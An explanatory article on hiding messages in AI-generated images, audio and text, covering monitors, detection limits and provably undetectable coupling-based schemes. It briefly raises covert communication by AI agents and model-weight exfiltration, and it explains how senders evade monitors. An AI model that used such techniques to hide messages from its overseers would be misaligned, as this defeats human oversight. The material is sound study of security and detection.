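# AI-generated media as cover for hidden messages

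## What does it mean to hide a message in ordinary media?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph, a voice recording or a letter, so that only the intended reader knows it is there. The *steganography* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines it as communicating "in a way that hides the existence of the communication". The practice is ancient. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells Herodotus's story of how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile plans from a message under the wax of a writing tablet.

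For most of the digital era, people who wanted to hide a message made small changes to a file they already had. AI models that generate pictures, speech and video can instead make a new file that carries the message from the start. Judging whether this makes covert communication easier or safer, for people or for AI agents, requires some ideas that are much older than the models.

### The prisoners' problem

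Introductions to the subject usually begin with a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. His own people carry the letters, and he reads every one. If he sees anything that looks like a cipher, he puts both prisoners in solitary confinement. The letters therefore have to carry the plan while looking innocent.

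Simmons had a real case in mind, which was secret at the time. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes schemes in which some of the signature's bits were not needed for the overt message or for the check, so they could carry something else. Such bits could have revealed to the Soviets which silos held missiles, in messages that American inspectors had read and approved, and the inspectors' check would have passed every time.

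Most of the field's vocabulary comes from this setting. A *cover* is an ordinary image, recording or video with no hidden message, and a *stego object* is one that carries a hidden message. The warden is called the *monitor*, meaning whoever watches the channel, and the monitor's task of telling stego objects from covers is called *steganalysis*. As in cryptography, researchers usually assume that the monitor knows the method and lacks only a secret key shared by the sender and recipient. Böhme (2010), in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, warns that this assumption fits steganography less well than encryption, because the sender also makes choices that encryption doesn't involve, such as which cover to use.

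Keys matter in practice too. In *Imperfect Stegosystems*, Filler (2011) says the first officially reported use of steganography over the internet was by a Russian spy ring that the FBI broke up in June 2010. The spies hid information in pictures they posted online. According to the press accounts Filler relies on, investigators used the keys to access the messages, and nobody seems to have credited a statistical test.

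### Content, existence and origin

Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption scrambles it so that an outsider can see it but not read it. Sometimes an outsider only needs to know that the message exists, as in Anderson and Petitcolas's example of enciphered messages between a soldier and a hostile government. They also mention a British police force that encrypted its radios and found that criminals reacted to the presence of encrypted traffic nearby. Governments can also block what they cannot read, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) notes about repressive states. A careful sender uses both techniques, encrypting the message and then hiding the result, so that a monitor who finds it still cannot read it.

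Watermarking is harder to distinguish from steganography because it can use much the same techniques. A watermark is a signal that a file's maker puts into it so that someone with the key can recognise where the file came from. Steganography fails if a monitor detects that a message is hidden. Everyone involved may know that a film carries a copyright watermark, however, and the watermark fails only if an attacker removes it or makes it useless.

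Some cases fall between the two. Anderson and Petitcolas repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher, annoyed by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s, had the government's word processors programmed to encode each user's identity in the spacing between words. The spacing marked a document's origin, but it would have worked best if ministers did not know about it.

### Choosing, altering or generating a carrier

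A sender can hide a message by choosing an existing file, altering one, or making one from scratch. *AAG-Stega* (2018), a paper on generated audio, repeats this classification from the steganography researcher Jessica Fridrich.

Choosing means sending an unaltered file and conveying the message through which file is sent. Every file is genuine, so a test on a single file can't detect any changes, although an odd pattern of choices might still attract attention. This method can convey very little information. Filler points out that the number of pictures the sender must look through grows exponentially with the length of the message. If each further bit doubles the search, sending twenty bits (less than three characters of text) would require searching about a million pictures.

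Altering existing media can hide far more data, and when Filler wrote in 2011, virtually every method for real digital media worked this way. It also leaves traces, because the scene, lens, sensor and compression software create regularities among a photograph's pixels, and a change far too small for the eye to see can disturb them. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) summarizes how hiding and detection methods developed. Early hiding methods distorted the image's histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness, so a basic chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, could expose them. Later methods kept their changes to busy, textured regions, where they affect the statistics less, but neural networks trained on many examples learned to find those changes too.

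Böhme explains that to alter a picture without a trace, the sender would have to preserve every dependency in it, and nobody has a complete list of the dependencies in natural images or sounds. For example, if a sender slightly shifts the phase of one channel in a stereo recording, a monitor can find the change by comparing the channels. Both recorded the same sounds, and natural recordings rarely contain a shift in one without a matching shift in the other. The comparison works even though the ear barely notices small phase shifts and a monitor who does not know where the microphones stood cannot tell what the phase should have been. Some designers tried to repair the statistics that detectors were known to check, but by 2010 none of these schemes had beaten a detector built to look for the repairs, and several were easier to detect than simpler methods.

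The remaining option, *generative steganography*, avoids the problem because there is no original to disturb. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025) describes the carrier as "synthesized rather than edited". If the file is generated with the same probabilities as the model's ordinary output, there is no trace to find, but this condition is hard to meet. According to the same paper, hiding too much data can distort the generating process and produce its own artefacts.

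In 2010 Böhme called this approach "rather theoretical", mostly because hardly anyone had a good reason to send computer-generated covers. A few mathematicians or artists might exchange colourful fractals, he wrote, but it would look strange if opposition supporters in an authoritarian state suddenly took up mathematics. Nor could a sender pass a generated picture off as a photograph, since the monitor could then look for ways the generator failed to imitate reality. The first difficulty has largely gone, now that ordinary people send each other generated pictures for no particular reason, but the second remains for anyone who claims that a generated picture is real. In text, where language models arrived early, Yan and colleagues already describe a general move from altering covers to generating them.

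### Monitors that interfere, and what a sender must give up

A *passive* monitor only inspects what passes through it, while an *active* monitor can also change it. Twentieth-century postal censors did both. Anderson and Petitcolas report that they deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

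In *sanitisation*, a gateway slightly alters every file, for instance by resizing or re-encoding it, to destroy any hidden message. This kind of active monitor does not need to know which files contain messages, but it does some damage to the files that don't. Böhme notes that photo-sharing sites unintentionally have much the same effect, since they recompress and rescale what people upload.

The sender must therefore trade off payload, detectability and robustness. The *payload* is the amount of hidden data an object carries, detectability is how easily a monitor can tell the object from a cover, and robustness is how well the message survives changes to the file. When a sender works by altering a cover, a longer message needs more changes, which give a detector more evidence. Robustness generally calls for redundancy, such as repeating the message or adding error-correcting data, which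 leaves less room for payload. By Böhme's estimate, even the best-known methods in 2010 could not safely hide more than 1% of the cover's size. At that limit, a three-megabyte photograph holds at most 30 kilobytes, roughly the text of a long magazine article.

The amount of data a photograph can safely hide depends on the channel and the detector as well as the photograph. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) consider a monitor who runs a detector and tampers with whatever gets past it. They count a transmission as successful only if the detector does not flag it and the recipient can decode the message. A better detector therefore reduces the safe payload, even if the picture stays the same.

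The trade-off also applies to generated carriers. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) restates it for AI images and also describes a weakness in some newer schemes. The recipient needs the sender's text prompt to recover the message, and a small error in the prompt can ruin the recovery.

### Where the randomness comes from

A generative model can be thought of as a way to draw samples from a probability distribution. Language models are the easiest example. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Some speech models generate sound waves step by step in the same way, and some image models generate pixels this way. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2023) treat text, speech and image models all as sources of random samples in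 *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*.

Diffusion models, which dominate high-quality image generation, work differently. They start from the *latent*, an array of random numbers that would look like static if displayed, and remove the noise in many small steps while the prompt steers the result. If a user asks twice for a dog on a beach, with fresh random numbers each time, the model produces two different dogs, which may face different ways under different skies. Both pictures are equally normal, and the model could have produced a vast number of others from the same prompt.

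Randomness in the cover makes a hidden message harder to spot, because the monitor doesn't know exactly what should have been there. Böhme and Filler both illustrate this with the digits of π, which look random but would make a useless cover because the monitor can compute them and see any change. An image model with a fixed prompt and fixed random numbers would be nearly as bad, since a monitor who knew both could run the model again and compare the pictures. If the monitor doesn't know the random numbers, there is no single correct picture to compare with.

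The usual measure of this freedom is entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a source that picks among 40 symbols with equal chances has 5.32 bits. The speech model that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested averaged only 0.35 bits per step, about as much uncertainty as a coin that lands on the same side 93 times in 100. A second of sound takes thousands of such steps, so the total is not negligible. Still, entropy sets a ceiling. Filler gives the entropy of the cover source as the most a sender can ever transmit without changing the source's statistics. Very predictable media have little room for a message even in principle.

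Nobody can write down the probabilities of all possible photographs, but a generative model's parameters determine the probabilities of its outputs, and anyone with a copy can at least draw samples from it. Filler wrote in 2011 that sources with known probabilities were rarely plausible things to send, and that nobody knew the probabilities of the plausible ones. Generative models come close to combining known probabilities with plausible output, which is the main reason they interest people who study hidden messages. The monitor can gain the same knowledge if they can find out which model the sender used.

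### Cover traffic

In an older sense, "cover traffic" means dummy messages sent as a defence against traffic analysis. Someone who cannot read messages can still learn a lot from who sends them, when, and how many. A military radio station might traditionally transmit at the same rate day and night, filling the gaps between real messages with meaningless groups of letters, so that a listener cannot detect a rise in traffic before an attack. Anderson and Petitcolas call the wider practice of concealing such facts about a message "traffic security", and note that many people consider steganography part of it.

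Here, as in Filler, cover traffic means the ordinary flow of media among which stego objects must pass unnoticed. Unlike the radio station, which has to produce every dummy itself, the sender of a stego image relies on pictures that other people make and post for their own reasons. The monitor uses those pictures to judge what is normal on the channel, but also has to search through them to find the stego objects.

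The relevant cover traffic is the traffic in the place where the stego object appears. A generated portrait attracts no notice on a site where thousands of people post them, but the same file would stand out in a mailbox that otherwise receives only invoices, even if its statistics were flawless.

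## How much AI-generated media is there, and why does the amount matter?

Nobody has a global count of AI-generated media. The best figures come from companies that run image generators or music services, and each company counts something different. The large volume of this media gives hidden messages somewhat better cover, but the world total matters much less than what a monitor usually sees from one sender.

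### Images and video

People create more than 3 billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second, in ChatGPT and other software that uses OpenAI's image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026). OpenAI does not say how many of these images people post or send. Someone who generates four versions of a party invitation and emails one to their friends adds four images to the count but only one to the traffic that a monitor could see. The figure probably also includes edited photographs, since the same tools generate and edit images.

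Google publishes a running total of files that carry SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own models and those of some partners add to their output. The total was just over 20 billion files in November 2025, according to *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). In May 2026, Google's chief executive said that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos in three years, along with 60,000 years of audio (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). By October 2026, the number of images and videos had passed 180 billion, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

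Going by those totals, SynthID marked roughly 3 billion files a week between November and May, and 4 billion a week between May and October. OpenAI announced in May that it was adopting SynthID, so adding these figures to OpenAI's would count some images twice, though it isn't clear how many. If OpenAI had marked all of its 3 billion images a week from then on, and everyone else had continued at the same rate, the total should have risen to about 6 billion a week. OpenAI may have introduced the watermark gradually, or rounding in the published totals may hide part of the growth.

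Google counts videos together with images, so its totals don't show how much AI video there is. The totals also leave out all media from generators that don't use SynthID. Google's public detector recognises marks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet firm Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Pictures that people make on their own computers with downloaded models mostly go uncounted.

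Older estimates are out of date. In 2023 the image company Everypixel estimated that people were making 34 million AI images a day with the main generators combined. OpenAI's tools alone now produce more than twelve times as many.

### Music

The streaming service Deezer runs a detector on the tracks it receives, so its figures count uploads. In early 2025 it was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. By April 2026 the number was almost 75,000, or 44% of daily uploads, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By October it was nearly 90,000, and on peak days AI tracks made up more than half of all deliveries, Wendel reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The count leaves out songs made partly with AI, and its accuracy depends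 on the detector.

Few people listen to these tracks. They account for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, which excludes them from its recommendations, and Wendel adds that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Someone monitoring Deezer's uploads would find AI music in about half the files, but in at most 3% of streams.

### Generated files no longer look odd

Böhme dismissed computer-generated covers in 2010, but researchers have since changed their minds. In *StegaStyleGAN*, a paper on hiding data in generated images, Su, Ni and Sun (2024) wrote that such images once counted as "behavioral abnormal" in covert communication, but that people now take them for granted because generated media pervade daily life. They offered no data for this claim, and there was far less generated media then than there is now.

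*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Among the music streamers surveyed, 74% thought they had none. A monitor can therefore infer almost nothing about someone from an AI track in their collection, since they may not know it is there. Sending a track would stand out more, because most of these listeners have presumably never uploaded a song.

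Su and colleagues also seem less sure of the change than their remark suggests. They say that generative steganography is secure in practice "unless the generated samples are regarded as virtually created". That exception should hardly matter if everyone takes generated samples for granted. They also present their system's ability to make pictures of real things as a step towards practical use. Their experiments used celebrity faces at most 128 pixels wide and bedrooms 256 pixels wide. An account that posted a long series of tiny faces or empty bedrooms would still look strange, even if AI pictures are everywhere.

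A file can also seem ordinary to people and still stand out to software. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test that asked them to tell two AI songs from a human one, but Deezer's detector picked out more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. It detects signs that a generator made the track, not hidden messages, but a monitor who wanted to examine only AI-generated music could start from its labels. Deezer built the detector because so much AI music was arriving and so much of the listening was fake, so in this case more AI media led to closer inspection of it.

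### More files to search

A larger flow of media also gives the monitor more to inspect. In October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for a SynthID watermark (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). People make about 1 million such checks a day across all Google's products, according to Rijo. Even if every check were of a new OpenAI image, only one in 430 of those images would be checked, and the watermark doesn't show whether an image contains a hidden message. The website also limits daily use and forbids bulk checking by software, so a monitor could not use it to screen a whole channel. A big platform can run its own tests, but as traffic grows, so do its computing costs and the number of innocent files the tests wrongly flag.

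The volume of AI-generated media helps the sender only if the monitor has to search everything. Suppose a company inspects the 2,000 images that its staff send out of its network each day. It has the same 2,000 images to check regardless of whether the rest of the world made 34 million or 430 million that day. An investigator who already suspects a particular person has even less to look through. Volume offers the most protection against a monitor who has no idea where to start, such as the operator of a large public platform looking for any hidden message from anyone.

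### Models that anyone can copy

The spread of generative AI can also help a sender learn about the *cover distribution*, the probability of each possible cover occurring in a channel. If the channel's ordinary files come from a public model, the sender can learn far more about this distribution than if they were photographs. One published model is enough, even if only a few thousand people use it.

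Most of the large image counts are for models that outsiders can't fully examine. OpenAI and Google keep the parameters of their main image models private, so outsiders can collect as many pictures as they are willing to pay for but can't calculate how probable each one was. They can study every step of the process in a downloadable model, but nobody knows how many innocent pictures from that model are in circulation. The billions of images in the company totals are therefore weak evidence that a sender who uses a downloadable model has many innocent pictures to hide among.

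Even a public model doesn't fully determine the cover distribution, because its output also depends on the prompt and often on a photograph the user supplied, and a monitor usually sees neither. Publishing the model can also help the monitor. Su and colleagues observe that several earlier schemes relied on the eavesdropper not having the model's parameters, and would lose most of their security if the eavesdropper got them. For their own scheme, they compare images that carry a message with images the same generator makes without one. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that pictures from that generator are normal on the channel where the sender uses them.

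### What is normal for one sender

A monitor compares a file with what the sender usually sends on that channel, and how often. Global totals don't provide that baseline. For example, Pichai reports more than 50 billion images from Google's Nano Banana models and more than 900 million monthly users of its Gemini app. That is about 55 images per user, but any given user may have made hundreds or none.

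To see how much the baseline matters, suppose a monitor has watched two accounts for a year. Account A has posted one AI picture every day, while Account B has posted one photograph every day and never an AI picture. On day 366 both post an AI picture, and no statistical test can distinguish either picture from the model's ordinary output.

The monitor first needs to know how likely each post was if the account is innocent. A simple textbook estimate is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened on s of the past n days, the rule gives the chance that it happens on the next day as

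(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For account A, this is 366/367, or 99.7%. For account B it is 1/367, or about 0.3%.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an account with a message to send that day would certainly post an AI picture. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the post if there is a message, divided by its probability if there isn't. For account A this ratio is almost exactly 1, so the monitor learns almost nothing from the picture. For account B it is 367. If the monitor initially thought that one account in a million had a message to send, the estimate would stay at one in a million for account A and rise to about one in 2,700 for account B.

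The monitor would still almost always be wrong to accuse account B. Plenty of people post their first AI picture for innocent reasons, and Laplace's rule doesn't account for them because it uses only the account's own history. A sensible monitor would also look at similar accounts, so the wider popularity of AI media would affect the ratio. OpenAI mentions a prompt going viral in September 2026 that showed people how they would have looked in the 1980s. If one in twenty accounts like B posted its first AI picture on the same day during such a craze, the ratio would fall from 367 to 20. It would fall less if account B's picture were an AI landscape, which the craze would not explain.

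Account A's daily posting gives it cover only for similar posting. If it posted forty AI pictures in one day, they would make no visible difference to a world total of billions, but they would be forty times its usual number. Its record on a picture-sharing site is also little evidence of what its owner normally attaches to work email. Comparing an account with its own past can only reveal a change. If account A has been hiding messages in its pictures since the first day, its record will look steady, and the monitor will have to compare it with other daily posters or test the pictures themselves. The monitor can test 366 AI pictures together from account A, but has only one from account B.

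## What has been proved about undetectable messages?

Testing account A's 366 pictures together helps the monitor only if hiding a message changes a picture's statistics, because the evidence from small changes then adds up. For a long time, nobody could prove that a method left no trace. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn noted in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) that most of the literature still consisted of heuristics, so a designer could say only that the known tests had not detected the hidden messages so far. Theorists have since proved that, under specified conditions, a message can leave no statistical trace.

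### How much a stego object gives away

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed treating the monitor's job as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the object came from the cover distribution, P_C, or it came from the distribution of stego objects, P_S. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two, which Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Discop* (2023), write as

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

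where the sum runs over every possible object x. With logarithms to base 2, the answer comes out in bits. To see what it measures, imagine drawing ordinary covers at random and asking of each one how many times likelier it was as a cover than as a stego object. The relative entropy is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin called that case perfect security. If the relative entropy is below some small number ε, the scheme is "ε-secure".

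A leak of 0.01 bits is roughly the difference between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 56% of the time.

Suppose the monitor will not tolerate a single false alarm. The detector then has to pass everything that could be a cover, and can flag only objects that covers never are. Call the share of stego objects it misses β. Sorting objects into "passed" and "flagged" throws away detail, and a standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, says that throwing away detail can never increase relative entropy. After sorting, a cover lands in "passed" with probability 1 and a stego object with probability β, so the relative entropy between the sorted results is log₂(1/β). That can't exceed the original leak, so

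log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, which gives β ≥ 2^(−ε)

For ε = 0.01, the detector misses at least 99.3% of stego objects, however clever it is and however much computing power it has.

Sometimes a detector does exactly as well as the bound allows. If 0.69% of a scheme's stego objects contain a feature that no cover has, and the rest look exactly like covers, the leak is 0.01 bits. A monitor who flags only that feature never accuses an innocent sender, but misses 99.3% of the stego objects.

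If the same sender transmits 1,000 independent objects, their relative entropies add up, so the total leak is 10 bits and the guarantee falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. In the flawed scheme, this is also the chance that none of the 1,000 objects contains the telltale feature. An observer who checks all of them will therefore almost certainly detect that the account is sending hidden messages, even though checking a single object would rarely reveal it.

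Most real detectors do raise some false alarms. If α is the false-alarm rate, the same argument gives

α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε

With a leak of 0.01 bits and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that examines objects one at a time can catch at most 2.7% of stego objects, and an actual detector may do much worse. The limit depends on the false-alarm rate. In the coin example, a monitor who allows no false alarms can never flag a coin as biased, even after 1,000 tosses, because a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails. A monitor who flags any coin that lands heads 538 or more times in 1,000 tosses will wrongly flag a fair coin less than 1% of the time and catch the biased one about 92% of the time.

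If the leak is exactly zero, a thousand times zero is still zero. This makes perfect security different in kind from very good security, since with any fixed leak per object a patient monitor eventually wins. (The square root law, under which the safe payload of an imperfect method grows only with the square root of the amount of cover, comes from the same accumulation.)

The match has to hold for the whole series of objects as well as for each object alone. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009), a longer version of the 2002 paper, criticises Cachin's own construction for assuming that every ordering of the covers is equally likely. Network packets, for example, normally carry consecutive sequence numbers, so a monitor would soon notice a computer that sent only odd-numbered packets, even though each packet was unremarkable. Their paper therefore defines a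 channel as a probability distribution over entire sequences, in which the probability of each object depends on the objects before it.

### Monitors with limited time

Cachin's definition requires security even against monitors with unlimited computing power, which is more than most senders need. Hopper and colleagues borrowed a weaker standard from cryptography, under which no test that runs in feasible time does noticeably better than guessing. They define it through a game.

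The monitor may first draw as many genuine covers from the channel as he likes. He then gets a sealed box and can feed it messages of his choice. The box either hides each message with a secret key and returns a stego object, or ignores the message and returns an ordinary cover of the same length. The monitor has to say which kind of box he has. His *advantage* is the difference between how often he says "stego" when the box hides messages and how often he says it when the box ignores them. A monitor who says "stego" 51% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has an advantage of one percentage point. The scheme is secure if every feasible monitor's advantage is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key length k grows.

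A real monitor might plant a document and wait for someone to leak it, and he would then know exactly what the stego objects were carrying. A proof that lets the monitor choose the messages covers this case, as well as monitors who know less.

The proof works by contradiction. Hopper and colleagues suppose that a monitor can tell the boxes apart, then build a program that uses him to attack the underlying cipher. They show that the program does as well against the cipher as the monitor does against the boxes, so if nobody can break the cipher, no such monitor exists. Unlike perfect security, this guarantee could fail against a monitor with unlimited time, who could try every key. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion tries a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

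In the 2009 paper, Hopper and colleagues also find two conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for this kind of security. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography also depends on this, although nobody has proved it. The second is that the sender can draw samples from the channel. This is necessary because anyone with a working scheme could feed it random messages and get outputs indistinguishable from covers, which would serve as samples.

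Protecting long messages with a short key requires an unproved assumption. *A One-time Stegosystem and Applications to Efficient Covert Communication* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2015) presents a scheme that is secure even against monitors with unlimited computing power, for any source with enough randomness, but its key must be proportional to the message's length. A pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a few random bits into many random-looking ones, can stretch a short key, but the scheme is then secure only against monitors with limited computing power.

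### The cost of knowing nothing about the source

These results cover any channel with some randomness, including photographs. However, a sender who takes photographs can only sample the cover distribution and can't calculate its probabilities.

Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, whose first version dates from 2005, worked out what this ignorance costs. If the sender can only draw samples, and wants each transmitted object to carry w bits, the average number of samples needed per object is at least

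(2^w / e) × (½ − ρ − εR)

Here e is 2.718, ρ is the chance that the recipient decodes the wrong message, and ε is the monitor's best advantage. R depends on how rare genuine objects are among all possible ones, and is close to 1 if they are very rare. For a scheme that is almost perfectly reliable and secure, the bound is about 0.18 × 2^w. Such a scheme needs at least 188 photographs to hide 10 bits in one of them, about 193,000 to hide 20 bits, and nearly 200 million to hide 30 bits. Filler had described this kind of exponential growth for senders who search through a collection of pictures. Dedić and colleagues proved that senders can't avoid it by using the samples more cleverly.

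The proof has to cover both senders who transmit only objects drawn from the channel and senders who transmit other objects. If a sender of the first kind draws N samples and sends l of them, he can choose from only a limited number of different series. With w hidden bits per object, there are 2^(lw) possible messages, and each needs its own series. Unless N is at least roughly l × 2^w / e, most messages have no series to represent them.

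Suppose the forger makes up an object instead of sampling one from the channel. Suppose also that only one in a thousand possible objects ever occurs in the channel, and that these are scattered so irregularly that seeing some gives no clue to the others. The forgery then has at most a one in a thousand chance of being something the channel could produce, so a monitor who knows the channel will recognise it as fake at least 999 times in a thousand.

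That irregular scattering is a worst-case assumption. Dedić and colleagues built artificial channels that look random to the sender but have a short description, which they give to the monitor. Real photographs follow many patterns that a sender could learn, and the theorem does not rule out a sender who does better by exploiting them. Dedić and colleagues conclude that any large improvement has to come from assumptions about the channel. They also give schemes that come within 2.5 bits per object of the limit, so a better proof could not raise the limit much.

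A sender can reduce the number of samples needed by hiding very little in each object. But at one bit per photograph, a 1,000-byte message takes 8,000 photographs, and a monitor would need little or no statistical analysis to notice an account that suddenly posted that many.

Computing effort limits how much can be hidden in practice, but much more could fit in principle. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) is about catching thieves who smuggle a model's parameters out through its answers. Its appendix restates an older theorem of Hopper and colleagues that a scheme exists for messages almost as long as the channel's *min-entropy*, a cautious version of entropy that counts only how unpredictable the most likely outcome is. The scheme is "inefficient", meaning that it may take an infeasible amount of computing. The paper cites the theorem to illustrate how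 hard covert exfiltration is to prevent.

### What a generative model supplies

For two decades these theorems had little effect on practice. Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues give two reasons in *Meteor* (2021). Earlier work had not shown how to find a sampler for anything as complicated as ordinary text, and its constructions needed more randomness than realistic channels supply. Ding and colleagues give a similar explanation for other media. Sensors and people used to create nearly all digital files, through processes too complex for anyone to model.

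A generative model is an already specified process for producing media, and what it gives a sender depends on its type. Some image generators turn an array of random numbers directly into a picture, so they can produce many samples with little computation. A sender who uses such a generator only to draw samples still needs exponentially many of them.

Models that produce their output step by step supply something more useful. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of the whole object:

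p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

where each factor is the probability of the next pixel, sound value or word, given everything before it. Someone with the model no longer has to discover by trial and error what the channel might produce, because the model lists the possibilities and their probabilities. The lower bound simply doesn't apply to such a sender, since it assumes ignorance that the sender no longer has.

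Knowing the probabilities still doesn't guarantee that stego objects will match them. Several early schemes for generative models came close without matching exactly, for a reason Ding and colleagues explain. An encrypted message is a string of random bits, so any particular string of l bits has probability 2^(−l), and adding such numbers together gives only fractions like 1/2, 3/4 or 5/8. A model's probabilities are almost never such fractions. If a model gives an option a 70% chance and a crude scheme picks it 75% of the time, that step leaks about 0.009 bits, which is harmless on its own. A sound recording with a thousand such steps would leak about 9 bits, enough in principle for a detector to catch nearly every recording. The actual schemes round far more finely, but small errors still accumulate over a long file.

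Before 2023, researchers knew how to get an exact match only for fairly simple sources. The easiest case is a channel that normally carries random bits, where an encrypted message already looks like everything else. For covers whose parts are all independent and drawn from the same distribution, Wang and Moulin showed in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) that the hidden message could grow in proportion to the cover's length. In the few earlier perfectly secure schemes, the payload per symbol shrank toward zero as the cover grew. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) allowed each item to depend on a limited number of the items before it. Its scheme does not need the source's probabilities, only a limit on how far back the dependence goes. The paper also proves that some assumption about the source is unavoidable. None of these results covers a modern model, whose next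 word or pixel may depend on thousands of earlier ones.

### Couplings

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that every perfectly secure scheme, whatever the source, can be described using a *coupling*, a general idea from probability theory.

In a café, half the customers pay by card and half in cash. Three quarters order coffee and one quarter order tea. These totals don't determine how payment and drink go together, and here are two of the many possibilities:

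| Customers who | Payment and drink unrelated | Payment and drink closely related |
|---|---|---|
| pay by card and order coffee | 37.5% | 50% |
| pay by card and order tea | 12.5% | 0% |
| pay in cash and order coffee | 37.5% | 25% |
| pay in cash and order tea | 12.5% | 25% |

Each column of figures is a coupling of the payment and drink distributions, meaning a joint distribution that adds up to the required totals for both. In either case, someone who sees only the drinks leaving the counter sees three coffees for every tea. However long they watch, they can't tell which column describes the café, or whether payment is related to drinks at all.

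In steganography, the encrypted message corresponds to the payment and the transmitted object to the drink. The monitor sees only the objects. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if its probability of sending each object, given each encrypted message, comes from a coupling of the encrypted-message distribution and the cover distribution.

The proof takes only a few lines in each direction. Start with any scheme that is perfectly secure. For each encrypted message x it produces object c with some probability, P(c | x). Multiplying by P(x), the probability of the encrypted message, gives a joint distribution. Its totals for messages are correct by construction. Its total for each object is

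Σ P(x) P(c | x)

summed over all the encrypted messages. This is the overall probability of seeing c from this sender, and perfect security means that it equals the probability of c among ordinary covers. Both sets of totals are therefore right, and that is the definition of a coupling. To go the other way, start with a coupling. Its totals for objects equal the cover distribution by definition, so a sender whose scheme follows it transmits objects with exactly that distribution, and the relative entropy is zero.

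Much of this follows from the definitions, and the theorem is not as deep as some of the lower bounds. It is useful because it converts a question about secrecy into one about tables of probabilities, which mathematicians were already studying for other reasons. It also shows that every perfectly secure scheme must correspond to a coupling. Ding and colleagues arrived at their scheme by a different route, but if their proof that it strictly preserves the model's distribution is correct, it too must correspond to a coupling.

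Security alone doesn't make a scheme useful. In the unrelated column of the café table, the drink reveals nothing about the payment, so a scheme built that way would be perfectly secure and carry no message. In the closely related column, anyone who orders tea must have paid in cash. The amount that one quantity reveals about another is their *mutual information*:

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

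where H is entropy, X is the encrypted message, S is the transmitted object, and H(X, S) is the entropy of the two taken together. For the café, the unrelated column gives 1 + 0.81 − 1.81 = 0 bits. The closely related column gives 1 + 0.81 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits per customer.

The second theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues follows directly from the formula. H(X) is fixed because the encrypted message's distribution is fixed, and H(S) is fixed because perfect security makes it equal to the entropy of ordinary covers. Only reducing H(X, S) can therefore increase the information. So a perfectly secure scheme carries the most information if and only if it comes from a *minimum-entropy coupling*, the joint distribution with the lowest entropy among those with the required distributions of X and S.

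Finding that coupling exactly is strongly NP-hard, according to *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025). This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Fast approximation methods can find a coupling whose entropy is at most one bit above the minimum. Using an approximation reduces only the payload. The security proof still applies in full because the result is still a coupling with exactly the right totals.

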